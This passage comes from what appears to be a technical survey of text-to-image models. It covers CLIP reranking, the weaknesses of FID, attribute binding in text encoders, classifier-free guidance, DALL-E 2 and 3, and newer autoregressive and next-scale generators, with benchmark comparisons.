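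Sampling can also start from an existing picture. Ramesh and colleagues gave DALL-E the top 15 rows of tokens from a photograph of a cat, with the caption "the exact same cat on the top as a sketch on the bottom". The network filled in the remaining 17 rows, sometimes with a sketch of a similar cat. The researchers had not built the model for this and did not expect it to work. Because the network generates tokens in reading order, it can redraw a rectangle only if that rectangle extends to the bottom right corner of the image.

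### Picking the best of 512

A single sample often didn't match the caption, so Ramesh and colleagues relied on CLIP to rank many samples. They usually generated 512 images per caption, then kept the top 32 for the showcase and only the best one for comparisons with other models.

Reranking does not change the Transformer. It does change what a reader can infer from the results. Suppose that 1% of DALL-E's samples for some caption are right. The chance that at least one of 512 independent samples is right is

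$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{512} \approx 0.994.$$

With 512 samples, a model that fails 99 times out of 100 can therefore show a correct picture 99.4% of the time, provided the scorer selects it. With 32 samples, the chance is 28%. For a harder caption, where only one sample in a thousand is correct, 512 samples include a correct one 40% of the time. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) compares current image models by the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, which it calls pass@k, a term from tests of program-writing models.

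The full gallery of 32 is more informative than its best picture. At a success rate of 1%, only about 5 of the 512 images would be right, so even a perfect scorer would have to fill the other 27 places in the gallery with wrong ones. If all 32 pictures match the caption, at least 32 of the 512 did, or about 6%. The success rate on the captions of OpenAI's best galleries was therefore somewhere between 6% and 100%.

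All of this assumes that the scorer can distinguish correct images from wrong ones. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) measured how well two recent models do so. One accepted 81–93% of correct images and 5–15% of wrong ones, while the other accepted 93–98% of correct images but also 40–70% of wrong ones. The difference is large when correct images are rare. If, again, 1% of samples are correct, then about 8% of the images accepted by a scorer that passes 90% of correct images and 10% of wrong ones will be correct. For a scorer that passes 95% and 55%, the share is under 2%, hardly better than the 1% without a scorer.

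CLIP is a fairly weak scorer for this purpose. *EPIC* (2026) points out that a single similarity score shows little about which requirement of a caption an image has missed. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) compared scorers on captions that test composition, using the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev and enough computation for about 64 attempts per picture. Selecting images with CLIP raised the score for spatial relations from 0.24 to 0.30 and the score for colours from 0.77 to 0.80. Selecting with ImageReward, which was trained on people's ratings of generated images, raised them to 0.32 and 0.83.

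Heavy selection also favours images that suit the scorer's quirks. Nichol and colleagues found a related effect when they steered a diffusion model towards higher CLIP scores during generation. This raised the scores more than another steering method did, but people thought the other method's images matched the captions better. The researchers suspected the CLIP-steered images scored well because of errors in CLIP.

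A scorer trained for the task can improve results far more. *SANA 1.5* (2025) generated 2,048 images per caption and used such a scorer to pick among them. On GenEval, a benchmark of short captions about objects, colours, counts and positions, this raised the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, from 0.42 on a single attempt to 0.87. On the captions about position, the score rose from 0.04 to 0.75. The scorer had been trained on two million examples in the style of the benchmark, though not on the test captions, so a general-purpose scorer would probably help less.

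Further training can help more than picking the best of several images. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared one image from a model further trained with reinforcement learning with the best of 16 from the original model, chosen by a vision-language model. The single image matched the caption for 68% of the captions. It beat the best of 16 by 8.6 to 15 percentage points under all but one of the variations the researchers tried.

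### DALL-E's results in 2021

Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL-E with three GANs trained on MS-COCO itself, the strongest of which was DF-GAN. For each of 1,000 captions, five crowd workers compared an image from DALL-E with one from DF-GAN and chose which was more realistic and which matched the caption better. DALL-E's image won the majority vote 93.3% of the time for caption match and 90.0% of the time for realism.

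That is a decisive win over the previous generation, but it doesn't show how well DALL-E alone follows a caption. The paper's standard procedure was to use CLIP to pick the best of 512 DALL-E images, so the workers were judging the model and CLIP together. They were also only choosing the better of two pictures, and an image can match a caption better than a distorted GAN picture does and still have the wrong number of surfboards.

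DALL-E's FID on MS-COCO was within 2 points of the best earlier model's. Ding and colleagues read the values off the DALL-E paper's charts as roughly 27.5 for DALL-E and 26.5 for DF-GAN. After a slight blur, DALL-E's FID rose only to 28.0, while DF-GAN's rose to 33.8. On the CUB-200 bird dataset, DALL-E trailed by nearly 40 points, and Ramesh and colleagues proposed further training on specialised data as a remedy.

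Reranking improved the MS-COCO scores up to about 32 candidates, with diminishing returns after that. The other 480 of the 512 candidates could still help, because FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its caption. If 1% of the samples for a caption are correct, going from 32 samples to 512 raises the chance of getting at least one correct image from 28% to over 99%.

This test became the most popular benchmark for text-to-image models, according to *CogView2* (2022), but FID is a poor guide to quality. When the *CogView2* team trained their model further on MS-COCO, its FID improved from 24.0 to 17.5, but people judged the pictures to be worse. Ding and colleagues found that DM-GAN had the best FID in their comparison before blurring but came last with human judges. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) explains that this is partly because FID relies on a network trained on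 ImageNet, whose features suit some kinds of picture much better than others. *BAFIS* (2026) also found that FID and human preferences disagree for more recent systems such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney.

The most informative comparison came at the end of 2021, when Nichol and colleagues set DALL-E against their own diffusion model, GLIDE. They asked people to judge 1,000 pairs of images on each question, with and without reranking for DALL-E. In a third version, they also passed GLIDE's pictures through DALL-E's discrete VAE, so that both sets were equally blurred. The percentages show how often GLIDE won at temperature 1, with each tie counting as half a win:

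| DALL-E's images | GLIDE's images | GLIDE more realistic | GLIDE closer to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reranked | Unaltered | 91% | 83% |
| Reranked by CLIP | Unaltered | 89% | 71% |
| Reranked by CLIP | Blurred by the discrete VAE | 72% | 63% |

Reranking reduced GLIDE's lead by 12 points on caption match but only 2 points on realism, so CLIP was mostly selecting for content. Blurring reduced the realism lead by another 17 points, which suggests that the discrete VAE caused much of DALL-E's deficit there. GLIDE still won every comparison with 3.5 billion parameters to DALL-E's 12 billion, after training on the same data with about the same amount of computation. Unlike DALL-E, GLIDE removes noise instead of predicting tokens, encodes the caption with a separate Transformer, and uses a technique called guidance to push each picture towards the text. The comparison cannot show how much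 each of these differences contributed to its lead.

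## How the caption reaches the image

In DALL-E, every image token can attend to every word of the caption. In GLIDE and most later diffusion models, the generator receives the caption only as vectors from a separate text encoder. If an encoder produced the same vectors for "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere", the generator would have no information to distinguish the two captions, however well it could render either scene.

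### What CLIP learns from matching pairs

Many image models have borrowed CLIP's encoders, and the way OpenAI trained CLIP explains a good deal about what gets lost. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes the task as predicting which caption goes with which image. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N = 32{,}768$. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_k$ for the vector of caption $k$, both scaled to length 1, so that their dot product measures how similar they are. The loss for the images, as *VeCLIP* (2023) writes it out, is then

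$$L_{\text{image}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i / \tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_k / \tau)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption out of all $N$ in the batch, and $\tau$ is a temperature that CLIP learns along with its other parameters. A second loss uses the probability of the right image given each caption, and training minimises the average of the two losses.

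This loss rewards the encoders for a detail only if the detail helps to pick the right caption out of the batch. If an image shows a red cube on a blue sphere, and the other captions in its batch are about weddings, trucks and lakes, the words "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" identify the right caption in any order. Which colour belongs to which object would matter only if the batch also contained "a blue cube on a red sphere". An encoder that disregarded word order would give both captions the same similarity, so its probability for the right one would be at most 1/2 and the loss for that image would be at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. But if only one image in a thousand has such a caption in its batch, disregarding word order adds only about 0.0007 to the average loss per image, and correcting it would barely lower the loss.

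Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, made this argument and tested it. They had CLIP find captions for 5,000 MS-COCO images, first with the original captions and then with the words in each caption shuffled. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the images with the original captions and 34.1% with the shuffled ones. They describe losses of this kind as marginal, which understates them, since CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers. Even so, a random guess would be right far less than 1% of the time, so CLIP can do most of the task without word order.

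Their benchmark, ARO, removes that shortcut by pairing an image with two captions made of the same words, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The model has to choose between them, and guessing gives 50%. CLIP averaged 59% across the 48 relations in the test and 62% on swapped attributes. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", which make up almost two thirds of the relation cases, it scored 49%. Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024) got a similar result in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, using photographs whose captions stay plausible when attributes are swapped. CLIP scored the right caption higher 63% of the time. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites work in which negation and counting also proved unreliable.

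If CLIP's weakness comes from a lack of look-alike captions in training, adding some should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on MS-COCO, adding to each batch a copy of each caption with words swapped, along with closely similar images. Accuracy rose from 62% to 71% on attributes and from 59% to 80% on relations. Further training on the same photographs without the added examples raised accuracy on relations only to 64%, so most of the gain on relations came from those examples. Accuracy on left and right stayed at 50%, perhaps because everyday captions seldom mention them.

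### Guidance: pushing the picture towards the caption

Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE's text Transformer, which has about 1.2 billion parameters, on the same task as the rest of the model, instead of using CLIP's text encoder. The Transformer produces one vector for each caption token, and every attention layer in the image network can use all of these vectors.

Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, has a dedicated operation for this step, cross-attention. For image position $p$ and caption token $j$, the weight is

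$$a_{pj} = \frac{\exp(q_p \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_p \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where the network computes $q_p$ from the unfinished image and $k_j$ from the token's vector, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. A patch of the cube should give high weight to "cube" and to the "red" in front of it. Nothing in the formula requires that, however, and the weight on "red" may also be high in the patches that will become the sphere. Errors of this kind go by the name of attribute leakage. Trusca and colleagues give the example of "a golden ingot and fish", for which a model may draw a golden ingot and a goldfish.

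A caption can also have too little influence overall. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans proposed in 2021. It needs a network that can estimate the noise both with a caption and without one, so Nichol and colleagues trained GLIDE for a while longer with 20% of the captions replaced by an empty text, written $\emptyset$. When the model generates a picture, the program makes both estimates at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

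$$\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x_t \mid c) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \emptyset) + s \cdot \big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \emptyset)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image, $c$ the caption and $s$ the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary estimate made with the caption. If the network estimates the noise at some pixel as 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, a scale of 3 gives $0.2 + 3 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

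The formula is based on Bayes' rule, by which $p(c \mid x_t)$ is proportional to $p(x_t \mid c) / p(x_t)$. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference, and the difference between the two noise estimates plays the same role. It points towards images from which the caption is easier to guess. An older method used a separate classifier to find this direction, which is why the newer one is called classifier-free guidance.

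Guidance makes pictures more realistic and closer to their captions, but less varied. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation*, explain that a higher guidance scale favours the regions a model has learned well, while pictures of rare combinations such as a "hairy frog" tend to drift towards common ones. Guidance also can't make up for a poor encoder, because it multiplies whatever difference the caption's vectors make. If two captions have nearly the same vectors, the program will push both pictures in nearly the same direction.

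### DALL-E 2: from caption to image vector to pixels

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI put CLIP at the centre of the generator. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, named the design unCLIP because it runs CLIP's image encoder in reverse. It has two stages. A prior takes the caption $y$ and generates a CLIP image embedding $z_i$, the vector that CLIP's image encoder might give to a fitting picture. A diffusion decoder then generates an image $x$ from that vector:

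$$P(x \mid y) = P(x, z_i \mid y) = P(x \mid z_i, y)\, P(z_i \mid y)$$

The first step holds because an image has exactly one CLIP embedding, so $z_i$ adds no information once $x$ is known. The second step is the chain rule of probability. To generate an image, the program therefore samples an embedding from the prior and then an image from the decoder.

CLIP already turns captions into vectors in the same space as its image vectors, so Ramesh and colleagues compared three small systems to test whether the prior was needed. Giving the decoder the caption's CLIP vector, in place of the image vector it had trained on, gave an FID of 16.55. Training the decoder on caption vectors from the start improved this to 9.16, and using the prior and decoder together improved it to 7.99. People preferred pictures from the full design to those from the decoder trained on caption vectors 57.0% of the time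 for realism and 53.1% of the time for the match with the caption. The caption figure had a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the prior did little for composition.

The team built two versions of the prior. The autoregressive version reduces the image embedding from 1,024 numbers to 319 with almost no loss, rounds each to one of 1,024 levels, and predicts them in order. The diffusion version works on the embedding instead of on pixels, and it gave better results for less computation. It generates two candidate embeddings and keeps the one more similar to the caption's embedding.

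The rounded vector records a picture's content, style and layout in only 3,190 bits (319 numbers of 10 bits each), so the decoder has to generate the details it leaves out. DALL-E's image tokens, by comparison, take 13,312 bits.

DALL-E 2's decoder is a modified GLIDE that receives the image embedding as four extra vectors alongside those from GLIDE's text encoder. Two further diffusion models enlarge its 64×64 picture to 256×256 and then to 1024×1024. Ramesh and colleagues kept GLIDE's text encoder, hoping it would capture what CLIP misses, such as variable binding, but it helped little. Their training method may be one reason. To make guidance possible, they blanked out the image embedding 10% of the time and the caption 50% of the time during training, so the decoder often received the embedding without a caption.

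DALL-E 2's pictures are more varied than GLIDE's but match the caption slightly less well. In comparisons between the two, people preferred DALL-E 2 70.5% of the time for diversity, 48.9% for realism and 45.3% for the match with the caption. Guidance explains part of the difference in diversity. As the guidance scale rises, GLIDE's pictures for a caption converge on the same camera angle, colours and sizes. In DALL-E 2, the prior has already fixed these in the embedding, so guiding the decoder improves light and shadow without making the pictures more alike.

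### Two cubes, and what an embedding holds

The loss of accuracy is clearest in captions that require binding attributes to objects. Ramesh and colleagues gave both models the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube" and report that DALL-E 2 struggled more than GLIDE to give each cube its own colour. They show sample images but no success rates, and a single prompt is weak evidence of how large the gap is.

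Ramesh and colleagues then ran a more informative test. They started from a finished picture with several objects instead of a caption, computed the picture's CLIP embedding and had the decoder redraw the picture from it. This process does not use the prior, so the prior cannot have caused any mistakes. In two examples objects still exchanged colours, and in a third their relative sizes were wrong. Ramesh and colleagues concluded that the CLIP embedding probably does not explicitly bind attributes to objects. They suspect that it does not record spelling precisely either, which would help to explain why DALL-E 2 garbled the words on a sign that should have read "deep learning".

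Later work suggests that the information is there but hard to use. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, first confirmed the known weakness. On three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects, CLIP chose the right caption over one with swapped attributes 56%, 51% and 50% of the time. They then tested each encoder separately by training a linear classifier for every kind of object to name that object's colour from the CLIP vector alone. On CLEVR, a collection of scenes with simple coloured shapes, the classifiers chose the right colour out of eight for 96% of the images and practically all of the captions, when tested on combinations they had not trained on.

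Those figures are less impressive than they look. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to register which colours were present but not which object had them. Linear classifiers still reached 66% on these encoders' image vectors and 85% on their text vectors. CLIP's 30-point lead over the control on images is still hard to explain unless its vectors contain bindings. In crowded scenes, CLIP's accuracy falls to about 60% for images but stays above 80% for captions.

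The two encoders apparently record bindings in different ways, and CLIP's loss didn't require them to do it the same way. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the text vectors by a single learned matrix, trained with swapped captions as counterexamples. This raised CLIP's accuracy at choosing the right caption over the swapped one on CLEVR from 58% to 95%.

Text in an image can easily make CLIP misclassify it. Given a photograph of an apple with the word "iPod" attached, CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". Yet when Ramesh and colleagues passed the embedding of that photograph to DALL-E 2's decoder, it drew apples and never an iPod. The embedding still contained information about the apple, even though CLIP had scored "Granny Smith" near zero.

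So it is too strong to say that the cubes' colours get mixed up because CLIP's embedding has no binding. The decoder might have been able to recover the colours, and it is not known why it often did not. Koishigarina and colleagues also used a smaller CLIP model than DALL-E 2's and tested it on tidy scenes. Either way, designers have reason not to make a vector trained for matching the only record of which object is red.

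### Encoders trained on language

Google's Imagen (2022) took a different approach. Its text encoder comes from T5, a language model trained only on text, by filling in missing stretches. Word order often determines which words fit a gap, so this training rewards representing who does what to whom more than CLIP's does. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) summarises the design: a frozen T5 encoder turns the caption into a sequence of vectors, a diffusion model generates a 64×64 image from them, and two more models enlarge it to 1024×1024.

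*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the Imagen paper, compares two text encoders directly. Google's researchers trained two diffusion models of 1 billion parameters each, one with CLIP's text encoder and one with T5-XXL, the largest T5. The models scored about the same on automatic metrics for MS-COCO captions. But when people judged which pictures better matched the prompts in DrawBench, the team's own collection of difficult prompts, they preferred the T5 model's in all 11 categories. Everyday captions like those in MS-COCO evidently do little to reveal the advantage of a better encoder, because a list of the words in the caption nearly determines the scene.

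Comparisons between finished models are less clear-cut. Trusca and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, which has a CLIP text encoder, and DeepFloyd IF, which follows Imagen's design and uses T5. Both were trained on the same data. The first row below shows how often a scoring model rated the picture a better match for its caption than for the same caption with the attributes swapped. For the other two rows, people judged pictures of two coloured objects.

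| Measure | Stable Diffusion (CLIP) | DeepFloyd IF (T5) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture fits the caption better than the swapped version | 59.1% | 69.3% |
| Both objects present, each in its own colour | 20.7% | 35.6% |
| An object shows at least some of the other's colour | 64.9% | 73.0% |

DeepFloyd IF, the T5 model, drew both objects correctly more often, but colours also leaked more often, and it failed on almost two thirds of these short captions. Part of the problem must therefore arise after the encoder. Attend-and-Excite, which corrects Stable Diffusion's attention during generation without changing the CLIP encoder, got both objects right 46.8% of the time, more often than DeepFloyd IF.

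Results on RareBench, a test of unusual combinations that Lee and colleagues used, also show that changing the encoder is not enough. SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion with CLIP encoders, averaged 52.0 out of 100, and PixArt-α, which uses T5, averaged 52.3. On the three categories with several objects, SDXL was slightly ahead, at 40.6 against 37.9. The models also differ in size and training data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of T5. Even a model trained on language may not pay much attention to word order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* notes that shuffling the words of a text harms BERT, another language model, much less than one would expect.

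Some developers combined the two kinds of encoder, as in Stable Diffusion 3 (2024), which uses both CLIP and T5. Since then, several makers of open models have switched to the general-purpose language models that also power chatbots. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, released in 2025, takes its caption vectors from Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts pictures as well as text and so can also process a photograph that the user wants to edit. FLUX.2 klein, released by the German company Black Forest Labs in January 2026, uses Qwen3. These encoders were trained on far more text than T5, and were trained further to follow instructions. It is hard to tell how much they improve binding, because each came with a new generator and new data.

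### Better captions for DALL-E 3

Even a good encoder can only pass on what captions describe, and a generator learns what "to the left of" looks like only if its training captions use such words. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper on DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty generators have in following captions to the captions they are trained on. People who write captions tend to name only the main subject. They leave out the sink in a kitchen or the stop sign by the road, the positions and numbers of objects, ordinary colours and sizes, and any text in the picture. Many web captions don't describe the image at all. One photograph of a bathtub came with an advertisement for a plumbing shop, and a picture of a quilt under an iron came with "is he finished...just about!"

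OpenAI's remedy was to replace the captions in the training data with better ones written by a model. This captioner is a language model that also receives the image, as a CLIP embedding, and predicts the caption token by token. Betker and colleagues first trained it on the existing pairs of images and captions, alongside CLIP's task of matching images to captions. It was competent but, like the people whose captions it had learned from, tended to leave out details. To make a version that writes short captions, they trained it further on a small set of captions that describe only the main subject. For a version that writes long captions, they used ones that also cover the surroundings, background, style, colours and visible text. For the bathtub, the short captioner wrote that a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor, and the long one added three pendant lights, a large window and a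 potted plant.

To measure the effect, the team trained three identical diffusion models with T5 encoders, one on original captions only, one on 95% short synthetic captions and one on 95% long synthetic captions. Each model processed about a billion training images, counting repeats, and then generated 50,000 images. The team scored these by the CLIP similarity between image and caption, multiplied by 100. When the test used original captions, both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the baseline, on a chart that spans only 1.4 points. When it used long synthetic captions, their lead was much clearer.

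Synthetic captions also carry a risk, because a generator picks up any regularity in its training text. If every caption began with "a" or ended with a full stop, prompts in another style might work badly. Mixing in some human captions guards against this. The team compared mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% long synthetic captions, and dropped the 65% model halfway through the experiment because it was so far behind. Among the others, a higher synthetic share always gave a higher score, though all the charted scores lie within 0.7 points of each other. The team chose 95% synthetic and 5% original captions for DALL-E 3.

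These experiments are well controlled, but CLIP's score is poorly suited to the question because it often misses swapped attributes. A higher score can indicate that more of the described objects appear in the pictures, but it gives little evidence that each has the right colour. The clearest gain also came on captions from the captioner that supplied the training text, which favours models trained on that text.

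The results for the finished DALL-E 3 address binding more directly. A vision-capable version of GPT-4 judged whether each DrawBench picture was correct. The last three rows come from the T2I-CompBench benchmark, where a question-answering model checks whether objects have the attributes the caption gives them.

| Test | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench, original prompts | 49.0% | 46.9% | 70.4% |
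| DrawBench, prompts expanded by GPT-4 | 52.4% | 51.1% | 81.0% |
| Colours | 59.2% | 61.9% | 81.1% |
| Shapes | 54.7% | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| Textures | 63.7% | 55.2% | 80.7% |

DALL-E 3 scored 22 points higher than DALL-E 2 on colours. It is unknown how much of that gain comes from the captions, because DALL-E 3 is also larger than the models in the experiments and has many other improvements that OpenAI did not test separately. It also uses T5, and does not send everything through a single CLIP vector as DALL-E 2 did. Betker and colleagues warn in a footnote against attributing the scores to synthetic captions alone. The scores are a poor measure of whether a model draws the right number of objects, since the GPT-4 judge did no better than chance at counting them. For that reason the team also asked human raters, who likewise preferred DALL-E 3 on DrawBench.

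### What long captions cost

DALL-E 3 learned almost entirely from long descriptions, but users mostly type short ones, and generative models do badly on input unlike their training data. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 expand each request into a description of 15 to 80 words before DALL-E 3 drew it, a form of prompt rewriting. For example, "A bird scaring a scarecrow" became a large bird with an impressive wingspan, swooping into a sunlit field towards a scarecrow that appears to tremble. The longer version makes clear that the bird is frightening the scarecrow, but it also adds details the user didn't request, including the wingspan and the sunlit field.

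On DrawBench, expanding the prompts raised DALL-E 3's score by 10.6 points, but DALL-E 2's by only 3.4 and Stable Diffusion XL's by 4.2. The judge compared the pictures with the original prompts whether or not the prompts had been expanded, so a picture earned no credit for showing the added details.

The other drawback is that the generator learns the captioner's mistakes. Betker and colleagues found DALL-E 3 unreliable with "to the left of", "underneath" and "behind". They attribute this to the captioner, which is also unreliable about where things are. The captioner gets all its information about the picture from CLIP, whose matching score distinguishes left from right no better than chance, so CLIP may be part of the cause. The failures they show include a park scene that should have a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and a horse that should be riding an astronaut.

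The captioner also makes things up. For botanical drawings, it often invented a genus and species, even when the correct name was printed on the page. For birds, it either invented the species or left it out. DALL-E 3 is therefore unreliable for prompts such as "Arum dioscoridis", a plant species. Recaptioning may have made this worse, because a web caption that barely described the background might still have had the right name.

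DALL-E 3 became better at rendering written words because Betker and colleagues made sure that the captioner quoted prominent text in its descriptions. The model can put requested words into a picture, but it sometimes drops or doubles letters. The team suspects that the text encoder, T5, causes these errors. T5's tokens often stand for whole words, so the generator has to learn the spelling of each one from pictures. The team suggests trying language models that work letter by letter.

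## Generating images token by token after DALL-E, up to GPT Image

After GLIDE beat DALL-E at the end of 2021, most developers of text-to-image systems chose diffusion. OpenAI returned to an autoregressive model in March 2025. By then, autoregressive generation had changed a good deal, and many systems now combine it with diffusion.

### Why diffusion took over

DALL-E rounded every patch of an image to one of 8,192 tokens, and it never changed a token after drawing it. A diffusion model avoids both restrictions. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks an image eightfold on each side, so a 256×256 picture becomes a 32×32 grid, the same size as DALL-E's. But each position holds several continuous numbers instead of a single token, so less detail is lost to rounding. Each denoising step also updates the whole grid, so if a cube starts to come out blue, later steps can still turn it red.

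The price was time, since early diffusion models ran the network hundreds or thousands of times per picture. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey of the field, describe how that number came down. A sampler called DDIM cut it about tenfold without changing the training. Flow matching then changed what the network learns. Take some random noise $x_0$ and a training image $x_1$, and mix them in proportions set by a number $t$ between 0 and 1:

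$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The straight path from the noise to the image has a constant direction, $x_1 - x_0$, and the network learns to predict it from the mixture:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2$$

If one value is 0.8 in the noise and 0.2 in the image, the correct prediction is −0.6 at every point on the path. A perfect prediction would let the program reach the image in one step. But many images could have produced the same mixture, and the network predicts an average of their directions, so the program takes several steps and corrects its direction at each one. Wu and colleagues compared ten technical reports on leading image models from April 2025 to April 2026 and found that flow matching had largely replaced the older noise-prediction objectives.

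### Parti, and what size alone could do

Google tested the autoregressive approach at a much larger scale in 2022 with Parti. Parti has an encoder for the caption and a decoder that predicts image tokens in reading order. In DALL-E, a word's vector could carry information only from the words before it. Parti's encoder lets every word attend to the whole caption, so the vector for "red" can carry information about the cube that follows.

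Google's researchers trained Parti at four sizes, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and gave all four models the same captions. One caption described a kangaroo in an orange hoodie and blue sunglasses in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a sign reading "Welcome Friends!" The small models left out parts of the description and garbled the sign, while the largest drew the scene and spelled the words correctly. Since the design stayed the same, this is better evidence for the effect of size than a comparison between rival products, though a few sample pictures cannot show how often the largest model succeeds. When GPT-4o's image generator appeared three years later, heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* named Parti as a forerunner with similar abilities but lower quality.

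The move to diffusion continued after Parti. Interest in autoregressive image generation revived as language models improved, because developers could reuse those models' architecture and training methods. In 2024 LlamaGen showed that a plain language-model Transformer trained on image tokens could match diffusion baselines, given a good tokeniser, enough data and sufficient size.

### Predicting a whole grid at a time

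Reading order is an odd way to draw. The program finishes the top of the picture before it has started the bottom, and it runs the network once per token. VAR, short for visual autoregressive modelling (2024), keeps the principle of predicting each part from the earlier parts but changes the parts. It predicts a coarse version of the whole image, then a finer one, and so on. A simplified version with six grids works like this:

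1. A tokeniser turns each training image into grids of 1×1, 2×2, 4×4, 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 tokens. Each grid records what the coarser ones left out.
2. To make a picture, the Transformer first predicts the single token of the 1×1 grid.
3. From that token it predicts all four tokens of the next grid at once, then all 16 of the one after, up to the 1,024 tokens of the finest grid.
4. The program enlarges the grids to a common size and adds up their vectors, and a decoder turns the sum into pixels.

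If $r_k$ stands for the whole of grid $k$ and $c$ for the caption, the model's probability for an image is

$$p(r_1, \dots, r_K \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(r_k \mid r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}, c).$$

This is the formula for an ordinary autoregressive model, with grids in place of tokens. The six grids contain 1,365 tokens, a third more than DALL-E's 1,024, but the network runs 6 times instead of 1,024. Wu and colleagues describe the gain as a shorter effective sequence, though here the sequence is longer and only the number of steps is smaller. According to their survey, VAR was the first autoregressive model to beat the diffusion transformer DiT on both FID and speed.

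The coarse grids cover the whole picture, so the model can place the cube and the sphere before it draws the edges of either. But it samples all the tokens in a grid at once, so neither of two neighbouring tokens can be chosen based on the other, and any mismatch between them can only be corrected in a finer grid.

Infinity uses next-scale prediction to generate images from captions. Its tokens are strings of bits, and the network predicts each bit separately. With 16 bits, it makes 16 yes-or-no predictions, where an ordinary model would have to score 65,536 tokens. The vocabulary can therefore be very large, which reduces the rounding that degraded DALL-E's images.

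### Next-scale prediction against diffusion

*Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, December 2025) compared two sizes of Infinity with four open diffusion models on GenEval and T2I-CompBench++. T2I-CompBench++ extends the benchmark OpenAI used to test DALL-E 3. All scores run from 0 to 1. "Colour binding" is GenEval's test with two objects of different colours.

| Model | Type | Parameters | T2I-CompBench++, mean | GenEval, overall | Colour binding | Position | Counting |
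|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Diffusion | 3.5 billion | 0.409 | 0.539 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.409 |
| PixArt-α | Diffusion | 0.6 billion | 0.364 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.438 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Diffusion | 12 billion | 0.478 | 0.652 | 0.470 | 0.185 | 0.716 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Diffusion | 12 billion | 0.486 | 0.674 | 0.505 | 0.263 | 0.597 |
| Infinity-2B | Next-scale | 2 billion | 0.471 | 0.680 | 0.590 | 0.270 | 0.597 |
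| Infinity-8B | Next-scale | 8 billion | 0.536 | 0.824 | 0.765 | 0.578 | 0.778 |

Infinity-8B leads on every measure in the table. On T2I-CompBench++ it came first in seven of eight categories and was within 0.001 of first in counting. It led clearly on colours (0.827, against 0.746 for the best diffusion model) and on the positions left, right, above and below (0.365 against 0.273). In the category for actions such as holding and wearing, all six models scored between 0.308 and 0.316, a narrow range that reflects the limits of the measure more than the models' abilities.

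Shahabadi and colleagues suggest that next-scale prediction may help because each stage builds explicitly on the structure already drawn. Their results can't establish this, because the models come from different makers and years and were trained on different data, and Infinity-8B is the newest of the six. The comparison within the Infinity family is more informative: the 2-billion-parameter version scores about the same as FLUX.1, and going to 8 billion more than doubles the position score, from 0.270 to 0.578. Size, together with whatever else changed between the two versions, made more difference than the choice between diffusion and next-scale prediction. The gain was smaller for depth relations such as "in front of", where the score rose from 0.406 to 0.414.

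The agreement between the two benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on detectors. The paper treats them as independent methods, one based on detectors and the other on rules, but GenEval applies its rules to the output of an object detector.

The result shows that autoregressive models are not necessarily worse or slower. Infinity-2B took 2.1 seconds per image on the team's hardware, compared with 2.7 for FLUX.1-schnell and 9.9 for FLUX.1-dev, although the FLUX models are six times as large.

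### One network that reads and writes pictures

The other line of work builds unified models, which combine image generation with a language model that can also take pictures as input. DALL-E also put text and image tokens in one sequence, but it learned language from captions, and it could use an existing picture only as the top rows of a new one. A unified model usually starts from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. The sequence before the new picture can include a conversation, an uploaded photograph and an earlier attempt, so the network can interpret a request such as "make the cube red".

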